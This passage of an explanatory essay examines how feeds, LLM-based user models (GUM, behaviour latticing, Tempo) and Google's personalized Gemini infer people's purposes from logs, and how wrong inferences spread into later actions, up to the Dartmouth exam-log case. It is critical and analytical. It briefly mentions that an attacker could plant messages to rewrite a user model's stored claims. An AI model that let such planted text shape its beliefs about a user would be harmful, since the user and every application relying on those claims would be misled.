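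This is the best evidence here that angry replies are a misleading signal for a feed, but it is thin. Only about 65 of the 961 reactions analyzed (6.8%) were replies, and both correlations are close to zero. Correlations that small would fit a simpler explanation, that replies carry hardly any information about people's values in either direction. Giving replies a heavy weight would still be a mistake, though a less perverse one. Epstein and his colleagues say their explanation still needs to be tested with an experiment.

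### Why someone opened the app

People can want a post and still not get what they came for. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), 68 people browsed their own TikTok feeds in ten-minute sessions and rated their engagement and the quality of the content. In one session, the researchers secretly hid a small, random fraction of the videos, and participants' experience quickly got worse. TikTok's full sequence evidently suited them in some way that the slightly thinned version did not.

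But the ratings did not cover why participants had opened TikTok. A man who wants to pass ten minutes before his train and a man who wants a recipe for tonight could both rate the same videos highly, though only the first would have achieved his purpose. If the second man forgot to look for a recipe, their logs might differ little. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to ask each man at the start of the session why he opened the app, then compare his answer with the log.

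Purposes that change between sessions would also be hard to capture in a lasting profile. Using donated viewing histories, Masood and colleagues found that people spend much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics change often.

### In defense of the click

People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide. A man might tell a survey that he would like more documentaries, then watch a quiz show every night after work. A service that relied on his answer would recommend programs he never watches. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, both for reasons like this and because people may give the answer they think a researcher wants.

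This objection applies less to the Twitter results than it would to a general survey. Participants were judging particular tweets they had just read, so they had less room to express vague ambitions. They might still have been embarrassed to admit enjoying a political fight. But when Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, while the share attacking that side stayed about the same. People trying to look fair-minded would perhaps have answered differently. The result also shows a drawback of following stated wishes, since such a feed could reinforce what people already believe.

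Another argument for clicks is that they are plentiful. Survey answers and presses of a "show less" button are much rarer, which makes them harder to predict. Platforms are partly responsible for this. In controlled tests on TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to get rid of unwanted content, but that the option was buried in the interface.

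Stated wishes are often too vague to use alone. If an Instagram user adds "painting" to her interests, the system can find videos about painting, but it needs her later behavior to learn whether she prefers watercolor lessons or museum tours. Most critics of engagement ranking accept this and want platforms to combine stated wishes with behavior. Milli and her colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back.

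An inferred interest can also be useful even if it wasn't the reason for a person's behavior. The man who bought knitting needles for his sister may need another present for her next year, and a well-timed ad for wool would help him even if the shop wrongly believed that he knitted. People may not know their own interests, either. Someone might not realize that they want a new car until they see an ad for one.

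Bashir and colleagues tested this last idea by asking people whether the ads had been relevant or useful. If people often misjudged their interests, they should have found many ads useful on topics they had dismissed. Mostly they did not, and ads tended to be useful when they matched an interest the person had already rated as relevant. But the test relied on memory, and someone who wanted a car because of an ad might well have rated cars as an interest when the researchers asked.

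## Assistants that infer goals from screens and email

An assistant that reads a person's messages has evidence that a fitness tracker lacks, because people often write down why they are doing things. If the woman with the tracker texts her sister, "Can't come before eight, the dog needs his walk," that message is better evidence of why she walks than another month of step counts.

Most of what appears on a screen doesn't include the person's reasons for doing it, but a language model can easily make up plausible ones. While an advertising profile might list "dogs" or "fitness" as an interest, a language model can store a whole sentence about why someone goes walking. Researchers have begun asking people whether sentences like these are true.

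### From a screenshot to a stored claim

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a General User Model, or GUM, out of plain English sentences. When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the user did. Email needs less of this processing because it is mostly text already. A filter then tries to remove anything the user would not want on record, such as a banking password.

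A language model proposes claims about the user from each transcript. It explains the behavior before writing each claim, partly because models tend to do better that way. When the first author kept switching between a paper he was writing and a video about ice cream, the model's explanation was that he seemed distracted, and its claim was that he periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing.

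The model also rates its confidence in each claim from 1 to 10, and the software converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. If a friend's wedding invitation is on the screen, the claim that the user has an invitation gets 1.0, but the claim that he needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because he never said so. Another rating estimates how quickly the claim will go out of date, which could take years if the claim is that the user is a doctoral student, or minutes if it is that he is eating ice cream.

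The GUM then compares new claims with old ones. It searches its store for claims on the same subject, favoring recent ones, and a model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated. The GUM rewrites the related claims together and rates them again. After the first author sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the GUM merged two claims, each rated 6, into one rated 10, which said that ice cream recipes regularly distract him.

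A GUM can also combine records from separate apps. The first author gave his own GUM his step counts and weight-training logs, and it inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that he was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. Step counts alone could not show whether he was busy with a deadline or had sprained his ankle. An unfinished paper on his screen makes the deadline more likely, although someone with a sprained ankle might also have an unfinished paper.

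### Testing the claims on 18 inboxes

Eighteen people each gave a GUM the last 200 emails from their main inbox, then judged whether ten of its claims, and ten from each of two simpler versions, were accurate. They rated about 76% of the full version's claims accurate, compared with 73% and 74% for the simpler versions, so searching and revising did little for accuracy. These steps made more difference to calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

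Shaikh and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A system that gives every claim 50% confidence scores 0.25.

In the wedding example, suppose the user has an invitation but already owns a suit. The first claim adds (1.0 − 1)² = 0 and the second adds (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, for an average of 0.08. If he did need a suit, the second claim would add (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the average would rise to 0.18. The system would have been right to suggest the suit, but its score would be worse because it gave that need a probability of only 0.4.

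On the email claims, the GUM scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised claims without searching for related ones. Every claim with the top confidence rating was accurate. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, meaning claims were true more often than their ratings implied. Underconfidence is usually the better error for an assistant because it leads to missed suggestions more often than unwanted ones.

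If 76% of claims are accurate, a system that gave every claim a confidence of 76% would score 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, which is only slightly worse than the GUM's 0.17. That system would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The GUM's highest confidence ratings did help separate the two, but it lost much of this advantage by giving too little confidence to claims that were true.

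The results were similar when five people ran a GUM-based assistant on their own computers for five days. They judged 79% of the claims accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Underconfidence was again the main cause of the poor score. Shaikh and colleagues still call these claims calibrated, which seems to overstate the result.

### Facts, habits and purposes

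Many of the claims in these tests were not about purpose. Shaikh and colleagues list five correct claims from the email study: that someone values their privacy, probably travels often, finds a website's notifications annoying, keeps their subscriptions under control, and knows that investments can lose money. These describe habits, attitudes and knowledge, and none explains why the person did any particular thing. In the screen study, people most readily accepted claims about plain facts, such as where they worked or what they researched.

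The 76% therefore mostly doesn't measure how often the GUM gets purposes right, and the study does not report accuracy separately for different kinds of claim. The study also deliberately showed people claims from across the range of confidence, so a random selection might have scored higher or lower.

Claims that came closer to motives were harder to judge. One participant sometimes ordered food delivery, and the GUM inferred that this person valued convenience and would pay for it. That may be right, but someone recovering from an operation, or without a kitchen for a month, would have the same receipts.

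Some errors came from treating the emails a participant received as evidence of their interests. One participant had received a phishing email, and the GUM inferred with fairly high confidence that they were interested in its contents. Other participants found that it focused too much on one part of their lives, such as a hobby or a recent purchase. Newer models will probably recognize more phishing emails, but inboxes would still contain many messages that reveal little about their recipients.

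### Grouping observations into motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to build a system that infers motives directly. They accept Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that predicting behavior is different from understanding the mental state behind it, and they object that earlier systems, including GUMs, mostly describe what people do.

One method begins with factual observations from a day of screenshots or a single chat. A language model looks for groups of observations that repeat, contradict each other or seem to be in tension, and proposes a motive for each group. It then uses the motives from different days as new input and groups them again. Every final statement comes with the observations that support it.

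In one example, a user called Amy asks ChatGPT to make part of her paper more theoretically grounded, then complains that the result is too pretentious. The system infers from this and similar exchanges that she wants to write faster with AI but has a strong voice of her own. After comparing several chats, it concludes that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

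The same observation can belong to several groups, which is why Zhao and colleagues call the structure a lattice. Suppose someone is juggling administrative tasks. This suggests that she takes on too much if it is grouped with a record of her volunteering for more lab duties, but that she is using small tasks to put off large ones if it is grouped with a list of unfinished important work. The system can keep both possibilities, which is a sensible way to handle ambiguity. But the interpretation depends largely on which observations are grouped together, and the log doesn't determine the grouping.

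The model's instructions are a further problem because they call for at least three insights from each set of observations, even when little has happened. They also suggest looking for contradictions and strange behavior. That leaves the model little room to conclude that someone acted, in Anscombe's phrase, "for no particular reason". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to overinterpret, and one participant found the statements "dramatized". The researchers suggest letting the model decline to interpret.

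Nine people compared the method with a GUM, giving 174 ratings. They rated from −3 to +3 how much they agreed that each statement about them was accurate, and that it revealed "something important about who I am, not just what I do".

| Average rating | Behavior latticing | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (says something important about who I am) | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it partly reflects a difference in aims. A GUM might report that a man uses a certain website to time his work sessions, which reveals little about who he is. Behavior latticing infers that the same man often turns to such tools only after tasks have piled up.

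Zhao and colleagues conclude that they gained this depth "without sacrificing accuracy", but the average accuracy rating fell by 0.42 points. Their main test of whether this drop could be chance gave a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. A model that allowed for each person giving several ratings gave 0.09, and a test based on the ranking of the differences gave 0.04, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

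Accuracy therefore probably fell a little, but nine people are too few to be sure, and certainly too few to rule out a drop. A small loss would be unsurprising, and Zhao and colleagues expected one, because a statement about motives is more likely to be wrong than a statement of fact.

The errors they describe are mostly wrong interpretations of real behavior. The system inferred that one woman browsed social media and booked personal appointments because she felt under pressure at work, an explanation she rejected. It observed another woman only during spring break, so it described her as she was that week. It told a man that the time he spent cooking with friends was in harmful tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, although he briefly wondered whether his cooking was a problem.

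Some indirect evidence suggests that the inferred motives are useful. Zhao and colleagues had 12 other people rate actions that an AI agent proposed for tasks such as writing a report. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. But the comparison agent had no broader information about the person, so the extra personal information might have helped even if some of the inferred motives were wrong.

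### Life goals from a week of screenshots

Tempo, a Stanford system, makes the most ambitious inferences of the three. It sorts screenshots into operations, actions, activities and long-term strivings. Sapkota and colleagues ran it on the laptops of 14 people for a week. Each participant first answered twelve questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities, but none asked directly about their goals.

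Tempo sometimes infers a single goal from many unrelated activities. Over several days, the first author watched classical music on YouTube, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news in his messages. Tempo grouped these activities under the goal of managing homesickness and cultural identity. He lives far from his family, so the inference may well be right, but people who aren't homesick also listen to music and order food.

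To find out which parts of Tempo helped, Sapkota and colleagues ran three versions on the same screenshots. The full version used the levels and the self-description, another used only the levels, and the simplest inferred goals directly from the screenshots. Participants rated each goal for accuracy and for alignment, meaning whether it captured something that currently mattered to them. They also gave each version's whole set of goals a motive rating for how well it reflected what mattered to them, not just what they did.

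| Version | Share of goals rated accurate | Average accuracy | Average alignment | Average motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels and self-description | 80% | 1.25 | 1.46 | 0.57 |
| Levels only | 79% | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 79% | 1.37 | 1.38 | 0.07 |

The scale again ran from −3 to +3, and in the first column a goal counts as accurate if it was rated at least 1. The versions score almost the same by that measure. The simplest one has the highest average accuracy, but its motive score is close to neutral. One participant said its goals felt more like things he just did, such as using a terminal or watching YouTube videos.

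The simplest version described another participant, who was making a computer game, as refining the game's feel and impact through repeated testing. The version with levels described him as wanting to create truly autonomous, interactive story worlds, and the full version described him as trying to establish a professional identity beyond his university course. All three descriptions could fit the same evenings of programming, but each goes further than the last in explaining them.

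The levels seem to help with motives. When Sapkota and colleagues combined the motive rating with two other ratings of the whole set, the version with levels scored significantly higher than the simplest one. The gap between 0.79 and 0.57 means very little, because each average comes from 14 people and is uncertain by about half a point. Even the higher score is less than one point above neutral.

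The benefit of the self-descriptions is harder to assess. Adding them to the version with levels raised the share of goals with positive alignment ratings from 73% to 87%. But the simplest version had an average alignment of 1.38 without self-descriptions, so much of the gain may only have offset a loss in alignment from adding the levels.

Self-descriptions also caused errors. One participant protested that she was "not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Another thought that Tempo had relied too heavily on the answers given at the start when interpreting mundane actions. This is the effect of a strong prior. If someone writes that fitness matters to her this year, a system that relies on her answer will interpret every dog walk as an effort to get fit.

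Tempo also sometimes grouped unrelated activities because they happened at about the same time or looked alike. It mislabeled the first author's administrative messages as an effort to build community and professional visibility. Too many of the inferred goals were about work, because laptops record more about people's jobs than about their friendships or health.

### Accurate about what, and about why

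An 80% accuracy rating for life goals is weaker evidence that a system can infer purposes than it sounds. Sapkota and colleagues asked participants whether each statement accurately described "something I actually do or try to do". Participants could agree because the statement got their behavior right, even if it got the purpose wrong.

Suppose Tempo inferred from the dog walker's log that her goal was "keeping up a routine of morning exercise". She might reasonably rate this as accurate, since she does walk every morning and walking is exercise. But she would probably disagree that it reflected what mattered to her. Tempo's simplest version shows this pattern, with the best average score for accuracy and the worst for motive.

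The GUM studies provide little evidence about motives because so many of their claims are about facts and habits. Behavior latticing is more relevant, since most of its statements are about motives and participants on average agreed with them. But these statements usually combine a description with an explanation. A man who reads that he turns to productivity tools after his work has piled up may agree because the timing is right, whatever he thinks of the explanation.

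People accept roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of what these systems write about them, but nobody knows what share of the inferred purposes is right. Tempo's 80% is a share of individual goals, while its motive score is an average opinion of a whole set of goals, so the gap between them is not an error rate. A better test would split each statement into what the person did and why, and ask about each part separately.

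### Accepting a flattering account

All these results also depend on people recognizing when an account of them is false, and they may not. The Barnum effect is the tendency to see personal insight in vague descriptions that would suit almost anyone. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media users who ask the DeepSeek chatbot to tell their fortunes. Many of those who give an opinion call the readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. Since fortune-telling doesn't work, the study attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, in which people notice what fits and overlook what doesn't.

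User models have an advantage over fortune-telling because they draw on real evidence about the person. But their claims about motives are vaguer than a claim that names someone's employer, which can be plainly wrong. Behavior latticing produced the insight that one doctoral student is always preparing for things as a way of putting off difficult intellectual work. This counted among the accurate insights, but it would probably strike most doctoral students as accurate. One participant in the GUM study suggested using such claims in place of zodiac signs.

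Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted goals without checking the evidence because the goals felt validating. The flattering language of the goals may encourage this, as when an evening of programming is described as asserting one's creative agency. A study could measure the effect by mixing in goals inferred for another participant and counting how many people accept them, but none of the three studies did so.

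A system's account may also change what people believe about themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) had 20 employees of one organization rate their own communication style, then showed them ratings that a language model had inferred from their workplace messages. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately well, but the model rated people too highly on socially desirable traits. After seeing the model's evidence, some participants revised their ratings of themselves. They may have learned something true, or they may merely have been persuaded. The researchers could see the change because participants had rated themselves beforehand, whereas in the GUM, latticing and Tempo studies, people gave their verdicts only after reading the system's version.

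Some participants also changed their behavior while Tempo was running. One worked harder than usual, one avoided distractions and one blocked WhatsApp for the week. A system that infers ambition from a log like this may be describing how the user wanted to appear.

The samples are also small and unusual. Most people in the GUM email study came from a university, and the five in the screen study knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance. Eight of the nine people who rated the latticing statements were graduate students in computer science. Tempo's 14 participants included eight doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers. These people spend much of their lives on laptops, so their goals leave more traces there than a nurse's or a bus driver's would. If anything, the systems would probably do worse on most other people.

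### Newer and larger systems

Asking people about every claim becomes expensive when a service has millions of users, so researchers have begun using language models as judges. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, trained models to turn search and click histories into descriptions of a person's interests. One of their datasets comes from an online service with tens of millions of users. They scored the descriptions partly for "truthfulness", but another language model judged this by checking each description against the log.

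Like Instagram's search for supporting events, this check can catch an invented hobby but not a wrong purpose. Choi and colleagues also found that the descriptions helped predict users' next clicks. That test would also miss a wrong purpose, since a man researching wheelchairs for his father will probably keep clicking on them.

Google brought this kind of inference to a consumer product in January 2026 with its personalized Gemini assistant. With the user's permission, the assistant can draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. Much of the inference happens when the user asks for something. The assistant searches for relevant records and fits some of them into the model's working memory, a process Google calls "context packing".

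Google lists several errors that it was trying to fix at launch, and most of them start from accurate records. The assistant may find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggest more concerts, even though the user bought them for a brother's birthday. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. If someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, it may assume they want running socks. It may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, an error Google calls "tunnel vision".

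The marathon example shows particularly clearly how an assistant can identify what a user wants but mistake the reason. The race and the wish for socks are both real, but the user may want the socks for the office. Google gives no figures for how often its assistant makes any of these mistakes.

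## How a wrong purpose spreads into later actions

A wrong guess about why the woman walks does not harm her until the tracker acts on it. Suppose the tracker could send her a message each evening suggesting a faster route for the morning. If she walks for exercise, the message is worth 1 point to her. If she walks for the dog, it is worth −2 points, because it irritates her and the dog likes to stop. Sending nothing is worth 0 points either way.

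### When a guess is good enough to act on

If p is the probability that she walks for exercise, the average value of the message is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

This is above zero only if p is greater than 2/3. The tracker's estimate is 0.6, so the message would lose 0.2 points on average, and the tracker should wait.

Now suppose the tracker stores only the more likely purpose, "exercise", without its probability. The messaging software treats this as a fact, calculates that the message is worth a full point, and sends it. The message still loses 0.2 points on average, because dropping the probability did not make the woman any more likely to be walking for exercise.

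Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to software assistants. A user either has a certain goal or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Once someone has put a value on each outcome, the assistant should act only if the probability of the goal is above a threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

B is how much better acting is than doing nothing if the user has the goal, and C is how much worse it is if the user doesn't. The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises C and the threshold. On a larger screen, the same window covers less of the user's work, so C and the threshold fall. When the user is in a hurry, going without help does more harm, so B rises and the threshold falls.

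Horvitz built this into LookOut, which estimated from the text of an email whether the reader wanted to schedule something and could also ask the reader. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one. Suppose that asking the woman whether she walks for exercise gains 0.7 points if she does and loses 0.2 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than silence if the probability that she walks for exercise is above about 22%, and sending the message unasked is better than asking only above about 86%. At 60%, the tracker should ask, but storing "exercise" as a fact removes the reason to ask.

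LookOut also handled uncertainty by doing less. When it couldn't determine a meeting's time, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and let the user choose. A tracker could similarly show the woman a forecast of rain at seven, which is useful whether she is going out for herself or for the dog.

Shaikh and colleagues, whose co-authors include Horvitz, used a version of his rule in Gumbo, their GUM-based assistant. Gumbo shows a suggestion if the probability that the user would value it is above:

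C / (B + C + M)

Here B is the benefit of a good suggestion, C is the harm from a bad one, and M is the loss from failing to make a good one. A language model estimates all three from the GUM's claims about the user, so a wrong purpose can distort several at once. If the GUM wrongly infers that the woman is trying to get fit, the model may also estimate that she would lose a point by not getting the message. With M at 1, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%, and a 60% guess is enough for Gumbo to interrupt her.

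Even with this rule, Gumbo made too many suggestions, because the rule applies to each one separately and doesn't account for how many others the user has just seen. The researchers limited Gumbo to one suggestion per minute.

### Two guesses merged into a certainty

A GUM's confidence ratings should keep it from treating a guess as a fact, but a rating can rise too high when the GUM combines claims. The GUM gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 to the claim that ice cream recipes regularly distract the first author. It based this on two claims rated 6: that he looks at recipes while writing, and that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting.

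Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, since two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion are usually stronger than one. Suppose a conclusion starts at 50% and each piece of evidence would raise it to 60% on its own. If the two are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they raise the probability to 69%, which is still far from certainty.

The two original claims also support slightly different conclusions. Both describe what he did, whereas the merged claim explains why. He might have sent the recipes because his colleague asked for one, or because the meeting had reached an item that didn't concern him. He confirms that browsing recipes is his favorite distraction from writing, so the merged claim may well be true, but the GUM didn't have enough evidence to justify certainty.

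A rating of 10 counts as a probability of 1, so Horvitz's calculation multiplies the harm from being wrong by zero. The assistant will then act however large that harm is. An assistant that was certain about the recipes might block cooking websites during every meeting, even when the meeting is about catering.

This example doesn't show that merging usually inflates confidence. Revision can also lower a confidence rating, and people in the email study judged every claim with the highest rating to be accurate. But Shaikh and colleagues report a handful of wrong claims that had high confidence ratings, and say the GUM sometimes connected two unrelated claims.

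### A purpose carried into other tasks

The GUM's designers want any application to be able to use its claims, so that a calendar can use what an email program has recorded. A mistaken claim can spread the same way. Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by writing messages intended to change a GUM's claims about someone, which would affect every application that relies on them.

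Claims can also mislead without an attacker. In one demonstration, a language model used the first author's GUM to filter his notifications. It let through a reminder about a conference registration deadline and held back the others, including a billing notice. One claim available to it was that he regularly ignores billing notifications. But he had generally been ignoring notifications because he got so many, and he had missed the early deadline for that same conference while he was busy writing. The fact that he ignored a notice was therefore poor evidence that he didn't need it.

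Personal Intelligence, Google's personalized version of Gemini, also carries information from one task to another. The table shows some of the errors Google listed at the launch in January 2026.

| What the assistant has | What it may overlook | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt for heavy metal tickets | They were a present for the user's brother | Suggest concerts nearby |
| An order for the first book in a series | The user returned it the next day | Recommend the next book |
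| Signs that the user loves coffee shops | The user asked for a trip to Australia | Plan the trip around coffee shops |
| An email about a job as a software engineer | The question may have nothing to do with work | Shape its answers around the job |
| Signs of a relationship | The couple has separated | Suggest an anniversary dinner |
| "I don't usually eat steak" | The correction itself | Suggest a steakhouse a week later |

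The concert and coffee-shop errors need different remedies. Correcting the false belief that the user likes heavy metal would improve every later suggestion based on it. But the user does like coffee shops, so a more accurate user model wouldn't prevent this "tunnel vision". To avoid it, the assistant has to work out what the user wants from this particular trip.

Corrections can also leave part of an error in place. Woodward suggests that the parent who is at the golf course only because of his son could reply, "I don't like golf." That should stop the offers of golf lessons, but it doesn't explain why he keeps going to the course, so Gemini might leave out his son's tournament if he later asks for weekend ideas. "I go to watch my son" would be a better correction, although Google admits that the assistant sometimes misses corrections.

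Wrong inferences might also affect future models. Google says it doesn't train Gemini directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce them. Woodward adds that Google first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data. A future model is therefore unlikely to learn that this parent loves golf. But if enough users accept answers based on the same mistake, it might learn to treat photos of a place as a sign that someone loves what people do there.

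Google has since found more uses for the same personal data. *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported in October that Personal Intelligence was coming to cars, where it could suggest restaurants to match the driver's preferences. Three days later, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported that Google would use this data for advertising if people had the feature turned on. The receipt for the brother's tickets could now lead to heavy metal advertisements as well as a bad concert suggestion in a chat.

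In November, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) described a new page where users can see and correct what Gemini remembers from their conversations. This may not help with an assumption that Gemini makes afresh from photos or receipts each time someone asks a question.

One user's experience resembles the errors on Google's list. In the Tom's Guide article *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell, the site's AI editor, describes asking Gemini for a chicken recipe. By her approximate account, Gemini replied that she would want to save time with recipes like this one because she would be at a book fair in September with her new book. The book was real, but she had asked only for a dinner recipe. She writes that similar things happened nearly every time, and that Gemini gave cleaner answers on her work account, which didn't have Personal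 Intelligence.

Caswell's comparison was informal, and the only harm was cluttered answers. She solved the problem by turning the feature off, but she also lost any help her personal data could have provided.

### When a response looks like confirmation

Once a system acts on a purpose it has inferred, its actions affect the behavior it records next. Suppose a woman watches one in ten of the videos a service offers her, regardless of topic. One week the service offers her 100 videos, ten of them about strollers, and she watches one stroller video and nine others. Because she has also been searching for a stroller as a present for her sister, the service infers that she is interested in strollers. The next week, half of the 100 videos it offers are about strollers, and she watches five of them and five others.

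Stroller videos have gone from a tenth of what the viewer watches to half because the service now offers more of them, although she is no keener on them than before. A service that counted only what she watched would treat the increase as confirmation of the purpose it had inferred. If it divided the number of videos she watched by the number it had offered, it would find that she watches one in ten stroller videos, the same rate as for everything else.

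Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of loop. In the main version, each simulation had 100 users and worked as follows:

1. Each user has fixed tastes, which determine how much they would enjoy each item. They can judge this almost perfectly before choosing, but the recommender has no direct access to it.
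2. Ten new items arrive at every step. For the first ten steps, the system simply shows users the newest items in random order.
3. Each user chooses one item. The appeal of an item is multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is its position in the list, and the user picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place has to be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to beat it.
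4. From then on, the recommender learns from all the choices so far, ranks the items again for each user and repeats the process for 90 steps.

The recommender treats each choice as evidence of taste, though its own ranking partly causes some choices. If it puts an item at the top of two people's lists, both are more likely to choose it. If they both do, the recommender estimates that their tastes are more similar and gives them more similar lists.

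Chaney and her colleagues tried four common types of recommender, such as one that ranks items by popularity and one that relies on what a user's friends chose. They compared these with an ideal recommender that had access to everyone's true tastes. To measure similarity, they paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

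When a recommender learned only once, halfway through, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. When it learned again at every step, their choices kept growing more alike without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four common types of recommender. Users who did worse than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to choose more like their neighbors. The feedback loop may have pushed them away from what they liked, although people with unusual tastes may also be harder to serve for other reasons.

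The simulation shows that a feedback loop can mislead a recommender even when nobody's tastes change. It doesn't show how large the effect is on a real service, because the simulated users have to choose something at every step and the results depend on how strongly position affects their choices, although Chaney and colleagues got similar results with other formulas. They also made a preliminary attempt to correct for the recommender's influence by giving some choices more weight. This made users' choices less alike and increased their enjoyment, so the loop is not inevitable.

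Epstein and colleagues suggested that X's algorithm treats angry replies as interest. If it does, a similar loop may occur there, because each angry reply would lead the algorithm to show the user more posts of the kind they object to.

Newer assistants can influence behavior more directly. In the Gumbo study, one participant's advisor had been asking them to listen to a podcast, but they had never got round to it. Gumbo produced an outline linking the podcast to the participant's research. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the outline got them to listen, and they then worked on the subject for hours. A log of that afternoon would suggest a strong interest in the podcast, but it wouldn't show how much of that interest was due to the advisor or to Gumbo.

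Another participant watched people play games online. Gumbo inferred which game characters interested this participant from where they paused and what they replayed. It then recommended other streamers who played the same characters, and the participant watched some of them. The inference may well have been good, but viewing that follows a recommendation is weaker evidence of interest than viewing the participant started without prompting. The study lasted only five days and didn't measure whether such responses raised the GUM's confidence.

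Feedback can also correct an error, depending on what the system suggests. If the tracker suggests that the woman walk faster and she never does, that is evidence that she doesn't walk for exercise. If it reminds her at five past seven to take her walk, she will appear to follow the reminder every morning, because the dog needs to go out anyway. Even an explicit complaint can be ambiguous. Gumbo turns a thumbs-down into a sentence saying that the user disliked the suggestion, but the user may have liked the idea and disliked the timing.

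### Exam logs at Dartmouth

People can ignore a bad suggestion, but they have less control when an institution uses a log to judge them. In March 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine accused 17 students of cheating in remote exams. The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) describes how the school built its case.

Students took the exams on a device that blocked access to study materials, and had to keep a second device nearby as a backup. After a faculty member reported possible cheating, the school suspected that some students had used the second device to look things up on Canvas, the website that held their course materials. Its technology staff searched the Canvas logs from 18 exams for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a study page related to an exam question. They found 38 potential cases of cheating.

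Some of the 38 cases were simple goal misattribution. The students had opened the pages during the exam, as the log suggested, but a professor had told them to use Canvas. The school's conduct committee soon dropped those cases.

In other cases, the school may have made a more basic error, about what students had done rather than why. Students often left dozens of Canvas pages open, and *The New York Times* found that such pages could generate log entries when nobody was using the device. The school maintained that its analysis had excluded automatic activity, but at least two students persuaded the committee that it had mistaken such activity for cheating.

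Even a page that a student really had opened could be weak evidence of cheating. A professor told the committee that the pages in one student's case contained nothing relevant to the exam questions. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the school's evidence to a photo of someone touching an orange in a grocery store. The photo wouldn't show whether the person bought the orange, stole it or put it back.

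Nine students then pleaded guilty in the disciplinary process, which seemed to confirm that they had cheated. One of them, Sirey Zhang, told *The New York Times* that he hadn't cheated but felt he had little choice, because the student affairs office had suggested that things would go better if he showed remorse. The dean denied that the office had advised students who said they were innocent to plead guilty. A guilty plea is normally strong evidence, but it loses its value if innocent students are about as likely to make one as guilty students are.

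The school dropped the charges against seven students and punished the other ten. It expelled three and suspended at least three more, according to *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. The newspaper also reports that Canvas warned in its documentation against using its server logs to make high-stakes judgments about individual users.

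NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021) reports that the dean dismissed all remaining charges in June 2021 and apologized to the students. KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students* adds that he cited new information from the company behind Canvas, and that the students' transcripts would not mention the proceedings. The school thus no longer relied on the logs to punish anyone, though this doesn't prove that nobody cheated.

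### A bike ride past a burglary

Zachary McCoy often rode his bicycle in loops around his neighborhood in Gainesville, Florida, and recorded his rides with the fitness app Runkeeper. The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020) reports that the app used Google's location services, so Google also had a record of his location. In March 2019, he rode past a house on the day it was burglarized.

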